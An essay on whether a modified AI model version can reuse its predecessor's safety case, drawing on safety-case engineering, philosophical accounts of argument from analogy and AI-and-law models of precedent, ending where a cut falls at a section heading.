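# Arguing that a new system version is safe because it resembles an accepted one

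## The argument that a new version inherits its predecessor's safety

Companies that build aircraft, medical devices, control software or AI models usually do so by changing an existing product. When asked to show that the changed product is safe, they argue that it is acceptably safe because it resembles an accepted one, so the older system's evidence still applies. This is a carry-over argument. The accepted system is the baseline, though the rules of particular industries may call it a predicate, a reference system or a reference model.

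A hypothetical company sells an AI assistant, now at version 3. Before releasing it, the company spent three months on a full safety assessment. Staff measured how much the model could help someone plan a cyberattack or make a biological weapon, and outside testers tried to talk it out of its refusals. The company then explained in writing why, given the results, it considered version 3 safe enough to sell as a chat assistant. Five months later, version 3.1 is ready. It starts from the weights of version 3 (the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model behaves) and has had several more weeks of post-training, the later stage in which developers reinforce the behaviour they want. Most of this post-training was on programming tasks. Version 3.1 can also run commands in a terminal on the user's computer, whereas version 3 could only write text. The company reruns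 a fraction of the old tests, gets nearly the same scores and wants to release version 3.1 based on the version 3 assessment.

### Safety cases, claims and evidence

The company wrote a safety case for version 3. Kelly (2003), in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management*, defines this as a clear, complete and defensible argument that a system is "acceptably safe to operate in a particular context". He says "acceptably" because absolute safety is unattainable, so the argument has to rely on some notion of tolerable risk. He mentions context because almost anything is dangerous if used the wrong way, and gives a house brick as an example. The context for version 3 was use in a chat window.

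*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) breaks a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement, true or false, about a property of a particular thing, such as "version 3 cannot give a beginner serious help with a cyberattack". Evidence is the material that establishes the supporting facts, here the test scores and the testers' reports. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim, for instance that a beginner would need help with exactly the steps at which the model failed. Kelly found from reviewing safety cases that their authors often neglect the argument, supplying hundreds of pages of analysis and leaving the reader to guess how it relates to the safety objectives. A company can get away with this for version 3 itself, but not when it wants to reuse the evidence for a different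 system, because nobody can check whether unwritten reasoning still holds there.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) puts the burden of proof on the developer by assuming a system is unsafe until someone makes a convincing argument that it is safe. It also says a safety case should state the conditions under which it holds. To cover later changes, its sketch of a case for a large AI model includes a buffer for one year of expected gains from better prompting and scaffolding (the software around a model), and for additional training, set at 10% of the pre-training compute. Once the system exceeds the buffer, the developer has to write a new case.

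If the safety case for version 3 contained such a clause, it would settle part of the question about version 3.1 in advance, since the company can add up the compute it spent on post-training. It is harder to decide whether the terminal counts as a year's ordinary progress in scaffolding or as something the original assessors never had in mind. That is a matter of judgement, and the company has an obvious interest in the answer.

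That judgement depends on whether the terminal is a relevant difference, meaning a difference between the new system and the baseline that could change the risk in question. The same change can be relevant to one risk and irrelevant to another. A terminal greatly affects the risk of damage to the user's files, but it probably has very little effect on what the model knows about pathogens. A relevant difference can also lie outside the product. *An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change* (Jaradat, Graydon and Bate, 2014) counts changes in operation and environment, as well as changes in design, as things that can invalidate evidence.

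### Why developers reuse evidence and why reviewers worry

People usually give cost as the reason for arguing that a new version inherits its predecessor's safety. Fenelon, Kelly and McDermid observed in *Safety Cases for Software Application Reuse* that a safety case for nuclear or other safety-critical software takes considerable time from engineers and managers in many disciplines. AI testing can also be expensive. *AutoformBench* (2026), which tests how well models formalise advanced mathematics, reports spending $125,606 to evaluate nine models, or about $14,000 per model for a single benchmark unrelated to safety. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the cost of running SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, in the thousands of dollars for some models, and describes such costs as prohibitive for independent and academic testers.

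These sums are small for a large AI company, though, so cost is a weak excuse for not rerunning an automated test. Time is probably scarcer. If the company in the example ships a new version every five months and a full assessment takes three, it will spend more than half its time on assessments. The outside experts who can test whether a model will help with weapons also have limited time.

The best reason to argue from the baseline is its operating record, which the new system cannot have yet. Kelly and McDermid point out in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance* that a first safety case rests largely on predictions of how the system and its users will behave, and that its owners then have to reconcile those predictions with operating experience. Version 3 has been in real use for five months. Laboratory testing of version 3.1 cannot reproduce that experience, and a developer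 who discarded the record to start afresh would know less. Fenelon and colleagues add that a sound method for analysing changes can prevent some errors of analysis, so careful reuse may improve safety as well as save money.

Reviewers worry because the size of a change is easy to misjudge. Fenelon and colleagues give the example of a nuclear reactor whose protection software shuts the core down when its temperature reaches a set point. The operator wants to raise the set point by one degree because a hotter reactor is more profitable. Physicists have to confirm that the core is safe at the higher temperature, and somebody has to show that the software still works. Whether the old test results are enough depends on how the compiler handles the new constant, a detail that the operator would never think to mention. If the recompiled program is identical, bit for bit, except for that constant,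 the old results carry over, because the change has not touched the structure that the tests exercised. But if the one-degree increase takes the set point from 127 to 128, a power of two, the compiler may replace an ordinary comparison with a faster operation and rearrange other code around it. The old results would then no longer carry over directly, and the engineers would need further tests to repair the safety case.

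The bit-for-bit version is about the strongest kind of carry-over argument, because the engineers know why the old tests still apply. The company has no comparable knowledge about version 3.1. Several weeks of post-training can slightly change a very large number of weights. Because nobody can interpret the internal mechanisms of large neural networks in causal terms, as Lee and colleagues note, the company cannot trace which behaviours changed along with the weights.

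Kelly and McDermid also worry about innocuous-looking changes that have little to do with code. In their example, a safety argument assumes that train drivers heed a warning buzzer in the cab. If the buzzer sounds too often, drivers learn to cancel it by reflex, and the argument fails although nobody has altered the train. Often the people who wrote the argument never recorded such an assumption, so a later reviewer has no way to notice that it has stopped being true. *Safety Case Patterns*, a separate paper by Kelly and McDermid, describes engineers cutting and pasting safety arguments from one project into the next. If the original is faulty, the copies have the same fault, and no one can easily find them all. Some serious accidents have followed this kind of reuse.

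The most cautious approach is to treat every change as large and repeat the whole analysis, but hardly anyone does this. The literature review *Safety Case Maintenance* found that industry still updates safety cases by hand, which is slow, costly and error-prone, and that the automated methods researchers have proposed flag more of the case than a change affects. Fenelon and colleagues admit that it is difficult to say when a component has changed enough to count as new.

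### Four claims that developers run together

A developer who says "it's basically version 3" may mean any of the following.

1. Version 3.1 is the same as version 3 in everything that matters to the risk.
2. Version 3.1 is at least as safe as version 3.
3. Version 3.1 is safer than version 3.
4. The company's safety board should accept version 3.1 because it accepted version 3, which is similar.

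To show that a new version still has what made its predecessor safe, the developer has to list the differences between them and explain why each one cannot affect the risk. Lee and colleagues give a typical example, an AI diagnostic tool with the same architecture and data checks as one that hospitals have used safely for two years. Only the interface has changed, so the developer infers that the new tool is safe. But doctors act on what the interface shows them, so a layout that hides a low confidence score could do harm even if the underlying model is identical. Similar test scores give the developer's claim limited support, since two systems can score alike for different reasons.

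"At least as safe" is a claim about measured outcomes, so even a completely different product could be at least as safe as version 3. To support the claim, the developer has to compare the new system directly with the old one under the same conditions, with a tolerance δ fixed in advance. If R is the rate of harm, the developer has to show that R(new) − R(old) is no larger than δ, with enough data to make the result unlikely to be luck. Statisticians call this a non-inferiority test.

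Lee and colleagues work through such an argument for a government office that replaced one of its two human reviewers of supplier bids with an AI model. On 200 synthetic bids, pairs of humans were inconsistent 3.0% of the time and human–AI pairs 2.8%, a difference of −0.2 points, against a tolerance of 5%. The new arrangement passes whether the tolerance caps the inconsistency rate or the difference between the two rates. But if it caps the difference, as the formula implies, an arrangement with 8% inconsistency, more than twice the human rate, would also have passed. Consistency is also a stand-in for correctness, which the office had no way to measure.

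A parity claim also inherits any flaws in the baseline. Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies of safety cases and found that comparative claims often relied on a baseline without stating whether anyone had shown it to be safe. One of their own illustrative scenarios has the same weakness, in that a developer considers a new language model safe because it matches ChatGPT and Gemini on safety benchmarks. The wide use of those two models is some evidence of their safety, but it doesn't replace an assessment.

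Claiming that a new version is an improvement requires the same comparison with a stricter result, and the claim tends to cover less than it seems to. In Kelly's sketch of an opening argument for a new car braking system, part of the argument is that the system improves on existing brakes through features such as emergency brake assist. He notes that the engineers can argue this only once they have established the baseline for comparison. Even then, a better feature does not necessarily make the car safer. If version 3 of a model complies with 2% of harmful requests and version 3.1 with 1%, the newer model fails half as often, but its failures can produce commands that run, while version 3's failures produce text. Improvements also make it harder to reuse old evidence, because the more the developer changes the system, the less that evidence describes it.

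The last claim is about a decision, and it appeals partly to fairness, since a board that accepted version 3 owes the developer a reason for rejecting a nearly identical version. The claim has to be supported by the reasons for the earlier decision. The board may have accepted version 3 because it could only write text, in which case the precedent counts against version 3.1. It may also have accepted version 3 narrowly or by mistake. Theorists of argument call this kind of reasoning argument from analogy, and treat it as a standard pattern with its own list of questions for testing it.

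The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI also blurs these claims, combining likeness, parity and improvement in a single category of "similarly safe or safer" models. Developers need not publish certain summaries for models that qualify, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. In *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk on the website of the research group FAR.AI, the speaker imagines a company that trains three sizes of model at once. The company demonstrates that one of them, Anthropic's Opus, is safe and applies similar safeguards to Sonnet and Haiku, for which it then has very few specific duties. If Opus is the most capable of the three, the company is reasoning from a harder case to easier ones. Version 3.1 is probably more capable than version 3, so its developer would be reasoning from an easier case to a harder one.

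### Three kinds of baseline and what "similar" means for each

The most familiar baseline is a certified design, such as an approved aircraft type or medical device. A new version usually counts as similar if it uses the same parts and materials for the same job in the same surroundings. This is the easiest kind of baseline to argue from because engineers can compare drawings and list every difference. Problems come from interactions between parts and from surroundings that turn out to differ.

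A developer comparing a new software release with an earlier one can list the changed lines exactly but may not know what they do. Fenelon and colleagues distinguish two ways of arguing from such a baseline. A black-box case relies on the program's failure statistics without examining its code, and those statistics can become invalid if people merely use the program more or less often or with different inputs. In a white-box case, analysts trace which modules could contribute to a hazardous failure. They can call a change benign if it touches none of those modules and brings no new module into the group. If a change puts a safety goal in doubt, the developer has to respond with more tests, a redesign or new operating procedures.

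The newest kind of baseline is an evaluated AI checkpoint, a saved state of a model's weights at one point in training. White-box reasoning is mostly unavailable here, and "the same parts" means little, because two models with identical architecture can behave quite differently. The case for similarity therefore rests on training history (the new model descends from the old one by a known amount of further training) and test scores. The product also includes more than the weights. Lee and colleagues stress that prompts, tools and users' workflows shape a model's behaviour so strongly that nobody can assess its safety apart from them. Version 3.1 changes both the weights and the tools, so how similar it is to version 3 depends on which sense of "similar" the company picks.

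| Sense of "similar" | Version 3.1 beside version 3 | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Parts | Same architecture, altered weights, one added tool | Which behaviours moved with the weights |
| Functions | Still answers questions, now also acts on the user's computer | Harms that only a system able to act can cause |
| Environment | Same customers at first, probably more programmers later | New kinds of request, arriving at a different rate |
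| Training history | Same pre-training, several more weeks of post-training | Whether practice at programming raised its skill at cyberattacks |
| Test scores | Nearly equal on the tests that the company reran | The tests it skipped, and anything involving the terminal |

Some of the old assessment's results are more likely than others to hold for the new version. The biology results are the most likely to hold, since the extra training was mostly about code, although a quick rerun would be a worthwhile check. The refusal results are less certain, because post-training is the stage that shapes refusals. A reviewer should be least willing to reuse the cyberattack results, because the company has trained the model on coding, a closely related skill, and then given it a terminal.

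## Argument from analogy and its critical questions

A reviewer who accepts the old biology results as evidence about version 3.1 but doubts the old cyberattack results is judging the analogy between the two versions separately for each hazard. Philosophers since Aristotle have tried to say when such judgements are good, mostly using examples from the courts and the natural sciences. They have worked out which premises an argument from analogy needs and which questions a critic should ask, but they have no formula.

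### Walton's scheme for analogy

Walton (2014), in *Argumentation Schemes for Argument from Analogy*, gives probably the most widely accepted form of the argument. In it, C1 is a familiar case, C2 is a new one, and A is any statement.

- Similarity premise: generally, C1 is similar to C2.
- Base premise: A is true in C1.
- Conclusion: A is true in C2.

For the company, C1 is version 3, C2 is version 3.1, and A is "this model is acceptably safe to sell". Walton prefers a slightly longer form, with one premise that describes the first case and another that A is a plausible conclusion from it. The longer form suits safety work better because nobody can observe that a system is acceptably safe. A board infers it from test results and a written argument, and can get it wrong.

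Three critical questions go with the scheme:

1. Are there differences between C1 and C2 that would tend to undermine the similarity?
2. Is A the right conclusion to draw in C1?
3. Is there some other case, C3, that also resembles C1 but in which people should draw a different conclusion?

A critic could raise the last of these by offering what Walton (2012), in *Story Similarity in Arguments from Analogy*, calls a counter-analogy. If the critic could point to another chat assistant that resembled version 3 and turned out to be dangerous, the company would have to explain why version 3.1 is more like version 3 than like that assistant.

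A difference between the cases sometimes only narrows the argument's conclusion. Walton's main example is Judith Thomson's 1971 defence of abortion. Thomson imagines a man who wakes up to find that strangers have connected his kidneys to an unconscious violinist, who will die if disconnected within nine months. Most people conclude that the man may unplug himself, and Thomson concludes that a pregnant woman may likewise end her pregnancy. But the man did nothing to bring his situation about, so Walton says the analogy covers only pregnancies in which the woman had no choice, as after rape. A carry-over argument can be narrowed in the same way. If the terminal is the difference that worries the reviewers, the company might still have a decent case for selling version 3.1 with the terminal switched off.

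### How precedent differs

The company may also tell its safety board that because the board accepted version 3, it ought to accept version 3.1. Walton (2010) gives this pattern its own argumentation scheme in *Similarity, precedent and argument from analogy*.

- Previous case premise: C1 is a case that someone has already decided.
- Previous ruling premise: in C1, the decision-maker applied rule R and reached finding F.
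- New case premise: C2 is a new case that nobody has decided yet.
- Similarity premise: C2 is similar to C1 in relevant respects.
- Conclusion: the decision-maker should apply rule R to C2 and reach finding F.

Walton builds this scheme on the one for analogy, and *Schemes for Argument from Analogy, Classification, and Precedent* (Walton, Reed and Macagno, 2012) describes analogy as the foundation of all reasoning from cases. But the two schemes use C1 for different purposes. In an analogy, version 3 supplies evidence. The company learned something about how models of this sort behave from three months of tests and five months of use, and if version 3 turns out to have been dangerous all along, that evidence now counts against version 3.1. In a precedent, version 3 supplies a ruling, which can keep its force after people have begun to think it was wrong.

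Courts tolerate this for practical reasons. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), following past decisions lets people predict what a court will do and plan for it, and if judges come to agree that a past case was wrongly decided, they can confine it to its own facts. The same encyclopedia's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* reports no consensus on whether arguments from precedent have any rational force. Legal theorists have built formal models of how a past decision constrains a later one, but a safety board has less reason than a court to feel constrained, because its consistency benefits developers but does not help a customer whose files the model deletes.

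The same paperwork can support either argument, so a reviewer may not be able to tell which one the company is making. The reviewer can ask whether the company would still expect approval for version 3.1 if the acceptance of version 3 proved to be a mistake. If so, the company is relying on precedent.

### Why a count of shared features is not enough

Both schemes have a similarity premise, and the obvious way to support it is to list everything the two cases have in common. Logic textbooks often present analogy this way. In one version that Walton quotes, if thing A has attributes a, b, c and z, and thing B has a, b and c, then B probably has z too. In the nineteenth century, John Stuart Mill thought that if two things agree in nine of ten known properties, and we know both things fairly well, the probability that the second shares any further property of the first is 0.9.

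The probability from Mill's rule depends on how one counts the properties. Suppose the company lists ten properties of version 3, and version 3.1 shares all of them except "can only write text". Mill's rule gives 0.9. If somebody then replaces the entry "same architecture" with eleven entries, such as the number of layers and their width, version 3.1 shares 19 properties out of 20 and the probability rises to 0.95, although nobody has learned anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also objects that Mill's reasoning treats the known properties as a random sample, when the sample is biased because the person who presents an analogy picks out the similarities and leaves the differences to the critics. In a carry-over argument, that person is usually the developer.

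Many shared features also have no bearing on the conclusion. Walton borrows a textbook example in which Lucy expects good mileage from a new Chevrolet because her friend Tom's Chevrolet gets it. The cars' similar weight, tyres and engines support her argument, while their padded steering wheels, tinted windows and white paint are irrelevant. A turbocharger on only one of the cars would weaken it. Walton therefore wants each factor weighed by its relevance. He is wary of numerical weights, which could be arbitrary, and would rather have the two sides argue over whether each factor matters in the case at hand.

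Things can also look different and still be alike in the way that matters. When two baseball fans went to court in California over a valuable home-run ball, the law professors who advised the judge cited old cases about people hunting foxes, ducks and whales. In both the baseball case and the hunting cases, one person tried to catch something, another interfered, and the court had to decide which of them possessed it.

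The most serious problem with the counting method is that a shared feature can weaken the conclusion. The encyclopedia gives the example of microbes in frozen Antarctic lakes, which some scientists take as a sign that simple life might exist on Mars. Mars was warmer 3.5 billion years ago, so present-day Mars is more like Antarctica. But cold makes life harder, so the case for life on ancient Mars is stronger. Similarly, if version 3 had an undiscovered tendency to obey instructions hidden in web pages, version 3.1 would probably share it, and the resemblance between the two models would be a reason to think version 3.1 is unsafe.

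### Hesse's and Bartha's accounts

The philosopher Mary Hesse did the most to replace counting similarities with a better method, in *Models and Analogies in Science* (1966). Bartha (2015), in *Analogy in the natural sciences*, reproduces her simplest example, a table with one column for the Earth and one for the moon, which somebody might use to consider whether there are humans on the moon. Both are spherical, but only the Earth has an atmosphere. The Earth has humans, and the moon's column has a question mark. Hesse calls the relations across the columns horizontal and the relations within a column, such as the one between having air and having humans, vertical. She sorts the rows into a positive analogy (known similarities), a negative analogy (known differences) and a neutral analogy (features of the first thing that nobody has yet confirmed or ruled out in the second).

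For version 3.1, the positive analogy includes the architecture, the pre-training and the scores on the tests the company reran. The negative analogy includes the extra programming practice and the terminal. How the version would score on the tests the company skipped belongs to the neutral analogy. A developer who reports "no evidence of a difference" may just have a large neutral analogy.

Hesse accepts an analogical argument only if it meets three requirements. The similarities must include observable ones, the vertical relations must be causal in some scientifically acceptable sense, and the known differences must not include any feature essential to the first case. For instance, physicists once used the flow of fluids as a model for the conduction of heat. Conservation of the fluid is central to the theory of flow, so once they found that heat is not conserved, the analogy was no longer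 acceptable by Hesse's standard.

These requirements are too strict in places. Benjamin Franklin predicted in 1749 that pointed rods would attract lightning, because lightning resembled the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory in twelve respects and points attracted that fluid. He knew of no causal connection between those twelve properties and being attracted by points, but the argument was still a good one. Which features are essential also depends on what the analogy is for. The terminal, for example, is a relevant difference for some risks and not for others.

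Paul Bartha's account keeps the vertical relations but loosens the other requirements. *Norton's material theory of analogy* (Bartha, 2020) restates its two conditions. The first, prior association, requires a clear link in the source (the familiar case) between the features the two cases share and the property the argument carries over. The link may be causal, statistical, predictive, functional or explanatory. The second, potential for generalisation, requires that nothing prevent that link from extending to the new case. In particular, no known difference between the cases may remove something the link depends on.

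A geometrical example shows how to apply them. Of all rectangles with a given perimeter, the square has the largest area, so one might guess that of all boxes with a given surface area, the cube has the largest volume. To assess this guess, Bartha would write out the proof of the result about rectangles, mark the concepts and assumptions it relies on, and check whether any of them is known to have no counterpart in three dimensions. Differences that play no part in the proof don't weaken the analogy, however large they are, so he would not begin by asking how much rectangles resemble boxes.

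A reviewer can apply the same steps to the company's argument. Version 3 most likely did badly when testers asked it for help with cyberattacks because its training had not taught it to write and debug that kind of code well enough. The extra programming practice may have changed that, so Bartha's second condition fails. The biology result most likely depended on what the model learned in pre-training, which is the same for both versions, so the link can plausibly extend. Both explanations are guesses, because the company has no proof to write out. The engineers who recompiled the reactor software were in a much better position, because they knew why their old tests had been informative.

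Even a successful argument from analogy establishes less than a company usually wants. Bartha claims only that an analogy which meets his conditions makes its conclusion plausible enough to deserve investigation, and he attaches no probability to it. Franklin took the same view, and after listing his twelve similarities he wrote, "Let the experiment be made." In science, following a false lead wastes some time and money, but a board that treats "plausible" as "accepted" puts users at risk. Unless the link is as well understood as it was in the reactor case, a good analogy between versions is mostly useful for deciding which tests can be light.

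### Is every good analogy a hidden generalisation?

Some philosophers think the analogy itself adds nothing to the argument. Aristotle already saw this possibility. He argued that it would be an evil for the Athenians to fight the Thebans because it had been an evil for the Thebans to fight the Phocians, and he supported this with the general claim that fighting one's neighbours is an evil. Given that claim, the example of the Phocians is unnecessary. Likewise, if every model with certain features is safe, and version 3.1 has those features, then it is safe, and there is no need to mention version 3. Without such a rule, these philosophers would say, the resemblance does not show that version 3.1 is safe.

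Lawyers treat differences similarly. Notes on legal reasoning from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center describe how a judge distinguishes a new case from an old one. The old case seemed to establish that feature F is enough for outcome H, and the judge now says that H requires both F and G. Suppose the board's rule for version 3 was that a model with low scores on the cyberattack tests may go on sale. Version 3.1 reveals an unstated condition in the rule, "and can only write text", which nobody had written down because every model at the time met it.

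Juthe (2015), in *Analogical Argument Schemes and Complex Argumentation*, replies that adding a premise can make any argument deductively valid, even an inductive one. The result is a different argument, and it misstates what the speaker knew. Juthe agrees that resemblance alone justifies no conclusion, since everything resembles everything else in some respect. But he requires only a link between the particular cases, in which some feature of the source determines the property in question and the new case has a counterpart to that feature. We can be fairly confident of such a link without knowing whether it holds in general.

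The computer scientists Todd Davies and Stuart Russell described a kind of general rule that supports an analogy without replacing it. Suppose that a used car's value to a buyer depends only on its year, make, mileage, condition, colour and accident history. Two cars that match on all six then have the same value, but we still need to know the first car's value, because the rule doesn't give it. In symbols, Q = F(P₁, …, Pₘ), where the factors P₁ to Pₘ fix Q. We may not know the function F, but we can take Q for the new case from the old one. A carry-over argument with a complete list of factors would be about as strong as a deduction. The reactor engineers came close to having such an argument when the recompiled program differed only in its set point.

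But people mostly reason by analogy when they can't list the factors that determine the outcome. The encyclopedia gives the example of drug trials on animals, a main purpose of which is to catch reactions that no theory predicted. AI evaluations are in the same position, since nobody can list the factors that determine whether a model will help with a cyberattack. The philosopher John Norton thinks we should forget about schemes and look for the local fact that makes each analogy work. For example, Galileo could infer mountains on the moon from points of light ahead of the advancing sunlight because shadows form the same way there as on Earth. Bartha answers that this works only when we already know such a uniformity, and that many respectable analogies are meant to establish one.

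I think the company should state any general rule it believes in, so that reviewers can look for models that break it. If it can't state one, its analogy is of the plausible kind, and the amount of new testing should reflect that.

### Schemes for safety engineers

Philosophers wrote most of these criteria without safety-critical systems in mind. Yuan and Kelly (2011), in *Argument Schemes in Computer System Safety Engineering*, applied Walton's method to engineering and proposed ten schemes, each with critical questions. The schemes cover arguments from hazard avoidance, functional decomposition, probabilistic fault trees, historical data, formal verification, verification testing, validation testing, diverse forms of evidence, redundancy and the development process. They do not include argument from analogy. The closest scheme is "argument from component reuse", which Yuan and Kelly mention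 as a possible addition.

This gap is surprising because engineers often reuse evidence, and reasoning by analogy enters through other schemes anyway. One of the questions about validation testing is how accurately the operational profile (the assumed pattern of use) reflects real use. Yuan and Kelly observe that engineers often base this profile on experience of other systems, so a test campaign that looks new may rest on an unexamined analogy.

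Argument from historical data comes nearest to a carry-over argument. A source shows how often some event has happened in the past, a standard attaches a label such as "improbable" to that rate, and the engineer concludes that the event is improbable from now on. Yuan and Kelly list five questions for it:

- How credible is the source?
- Is it consistent with other sources?
- Does the rate really deserve the label?
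- How likely is the past to represent the future?
- Have there been any changes that invalidate the past experience?

The last is their Modification Question, which they illustrate with the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. Its safety case rated fuel leaks improbable based on in-service data, although the aircraft had been modified for in-flight refuelling.

Yuan and Kelly have in mind a system with its own history, for which modification is one of five possible problems. In a carry-over argument, the reviewer already knows that something has changed, so the useful question is which parts of the old experience the change invalidates. Their question about diverse evidence, which is about whether the separate pieces of evidence are independent, also applies here. The company might offer the old assessment and the matching scores on the rerun tests as two grounds for accepting version 3.1,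 but both come from the same set of test questions, so neither will reveal a behaviour that those questions miss.

Yuan and Kelly suggest that the Nimrod accident might not have happened if reviewers had asked these questions. They say this in hindsight, and their paper reports no trial in which reviewers who had the questions found more flaws than reviewers who didn't. A more modest case for using the questions as a checklist is that they take little effort to ask, and a developer learns something from being unable to answer one.

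### Eight questions for a carry-over argument

Put together, these accounts yield a working list.

| Question | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Was the baseline's acceptance sound? | Walton's question about the conclusion in the first case |
| Would a board accept the baseline today? | The practice of confining precedents that judges now think wrong |
| What changed? | Yuan and Kelly's Modification Question |
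| Could the change affect this hazard? | Bartha's condition that no critical difference block the link |
| Is the use the same? | Yuan and Kelly's question about the operational profile |
| Could the old tests detect the change? | Hesse's neutral analogy, the features nobody has compared |
| What counts against the comparison? | Walton's counter-analogy |
| How far is the baseline from the last full assessment? | None of the schemes, which each compare one old case with one new one |

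The acceptance of version 3 looks sound on paper, and the company can now check it against five months of use. If customers have got working attack code out of version 3, the base premise is false and there is no finding of safety to extend to the new version. Whether a board would accept version 3 today is a separate question, because people may have found new ways around refusals or the company may have tightened its own limits. Version 3 would then be a poor baseline, even if it was acceptable when it was approved.

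The company knows that it changed the weights and the tools. Those changes matter least for biology and a good deal for cyberattacks. For damage to users' files, there is no old evidence to reuse, however similar the models are. Version 3 could not alter anyone's files, so its clean record on that hazard doesn't show how carefully it would have behaved with a terminal.

The use also differs, since version 3.1 can act before a person has read its output. The old tests scored written answers, so they can detect a gain in what the model knows but not a new habit of running risky commands. To check how sensitive its tests are, the company could train a copy of version 3 to be slightly more willing to help with attacks. It could then run the same subset of tests on that copy as it reran on version 3.1. If the scores barely change, the near-identical scores of version 3.1 are weak evidence that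 it resembles version 3.

Someone other than the people who want to ship version 3.1 should look for evidence against the comparison. Bartha frames every analogy as an exchange between an enthusiastic advocate and a polite, moderately sceptical critic. Yuan and Kelly quote a British defence standard under which people should challenge the evidence and arguments in a safety case throughout the system's life "in an attempt to refute them". Here the critic would search for other chat assistants, from this company or its rivals, that gained a terminal, and ask what went wrong with them. One bad case among these similar systems would be a better guide to the terminal's risks than anything in the record of version 3.

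Version 3.1 does well on the last question because its baseline is the model the company fully assessed. Version 3.2 won't have that advantage if the company compares it only with version 3.1.

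## Legal models of precedent and relevant similarity

A reviewer using Walton's questions looks for differences that matter, but the two sides must still argue about which ones do. Researchers in AI and law, who write computer programs that model legal argument, needed a stricter test because a program requires explicit rules. Since the 1980s they have defined what makes a difference relevant and when past decisions determine how a judge must rule. These definitions are short enough to apply by hand to a safety board's record.

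### HYPO and CATO

In 1987, Edwina Rissland and Kevin Ashley described HYPO, a program that generates arguments about American trade secret law, where a plaintiff typically claims that the defendant misused a secret such as a manufacturing process. HYPO describes each past case along dimensions, which are aspects of a case with a range of values that increasingly favour one party. For example, the more outsiders the plaintiff has told about the secret, the stronger the defendant's position. But *Using Argumentation Schemes to Model Legal Reasoning* (2022) notes that 10 of HYPO's 13 dimensions were simply true or false.

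Prakken (2021), in *A Formal Analysis of some Factor- and Precedent-based Accounts of Precedential Constraint*, summarises HYPO's rules for citing precedents. A lawyer may cite a precedent if the lawyer's side won it and the new case is at least as strong for that side on at least one dimension. Many cases pass this weak test, so HYPO ranks them by how closely they are on point. Precedent X is more on point than precedent Y if X shares with the new case every dimension that Y shares with it, and at least one more. The most on-point cases are those that no other case outranks. If X and Y each share a dimension with the new case that the other does not, HYPO ranks neither above the other.

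HYPO's ranking avoids the problem with Mill's rule because it compares sets of shared features without counting them. Replacing one shared feature with eleven that always occur together would not change the order of the precedents.

The opposing lawyer can answer a citation with a counterexample, a citable case that went the other way. The lawyer can also distinguish the precedent by pointing to a dimension on which it favored its winner more strongly than the new dispute favors the side citing it. HYPO generates such exchanges as two good lawyers might conduct them, without deciding which side should win.

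CATO, a program that Vincent Aleven and Ashley developed in the 1990s to teach law students to argue from cases, replaces dimensions with factors. A factor is a pattern of facts that tends to favour one side, and it either applies in a given case or doesn't. A lawyer can distinguish a precedent in CATO if the new case has a factor against the precedent's winning side that the precedent lacked, or lacks a factor that favoured that side in the precedent. Any other difference in factors makes the new case stronger for that side, so it is no reason to decide differently.

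CATO also arranges its factors in a hierarchy, with abstract factors above concrete ones. Deceiving the plaintiff and bribing the plaintiff's employee are separate factors, but both count towards the abstract factor of using questionable means. Suppose the defendant's lawyer objects that the precedent involved deception and the new case only bribery. The plaintiff's lawyer can downplay this distinction by arguing that both defendants got the secret by questionable means. If the new defendant used no questionable means, the defence can emphasise the distinction instead.

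Engineers argue the same way when they replace one safeguard with another. A developer who removes a filter on a model's outputs and trains the model to refuse more often may say that both measures "prevent misuse". But users might be able to talk the model out of refusing even if they couldn't talk their way past a separate filter. Putting both measures under the same abstract label doesn't show that they are equivalent, and the person who drew up the hierarchy may have assumed that they were.

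### Horty's result model, with an example

Bench-Capon's *HYPO'S Legacy* lists the work that followed HYPO, including a definition of precedential constraint he worked on with the philosopher John Horty. In 2011, Horty had asked when past decisions leave a judge only one permissible outcome. His result model recognises only a fortiori arguments, in which anyone who accepted a harder case must also accept an easier one.

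Suppose a board has decided an earlier case P and now has to decide a new case N. Write Pro(P) for the set of factors that favoured the decision in P, and Con(P) for the set of factors against it. The board must decide N in the same way if

Pro(P) ⊆ Pro(N) and Con(N) ⊆ Con(P).

In words, N has every favourable factor that P had, and no unfavourable factor that P lacked. Prakken turns this into a list of relevant differences:

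D(P, N) = (Pro(P) \ Pro(N)) ∪ (Con(N) \ Con(P)).

The list contains the favourable factors that N has lost and the unfavourable ones it has gained. Prakken proves that the result model dictates an outcome exactly when some precedent with that outcome has an empty list.

Suppose a safety board reviews AI agents for a single hazard, help with cyberattacks. It has accepted system A, which has two safeguards. A has no network access (F1), and a separate program called a misuse classifier screens its users' requests for signs of abuse (F2). A also has one risk factor, a high score on tests of hacking skill (R1). The board then reviews three more systems. System B has A's safeguards plus staff review of every session's logs (F3). System C has A's safeguards but works on its own for many hours at a time (R2). System D has no misuse classifier.

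| System | Safeguards | Risk factors | Relevant differences from A | Result model | Reason model, if the board accepted A on F1 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | F1, F2, F3 | R1 | None | Must accept | Must accept |
| C | F1, F2 | R1, R2 | R2 gained | Open | Open |
| D | F1 | R1 | F2 lost | Open | Must accept |

The board has to accept B unless its members say that they were wrong about A or that B has a risk missing from their list of factors, and either admission would be useful to them.

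The board can distinguish A because of C's long autonomous runs. It may still accept C, since under the result model A does not settle the matter either way. Adding log review to C would not change this. R2 would remain a relevant difference, because the result model cannot weigh a new safeguard against a new risk.

Whatever the board decides about C also becomes a precedent. If it rejects C, the risk factors are the ones that favour the decision, so the board must also reject any system that has both R1 and R2 and no safeguards other than F1 and F2. It could still accept or reject a system with all three safeguards and both risks. Each decision settles some future cases and leaves the rest to someone's judgement.

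### The reason model

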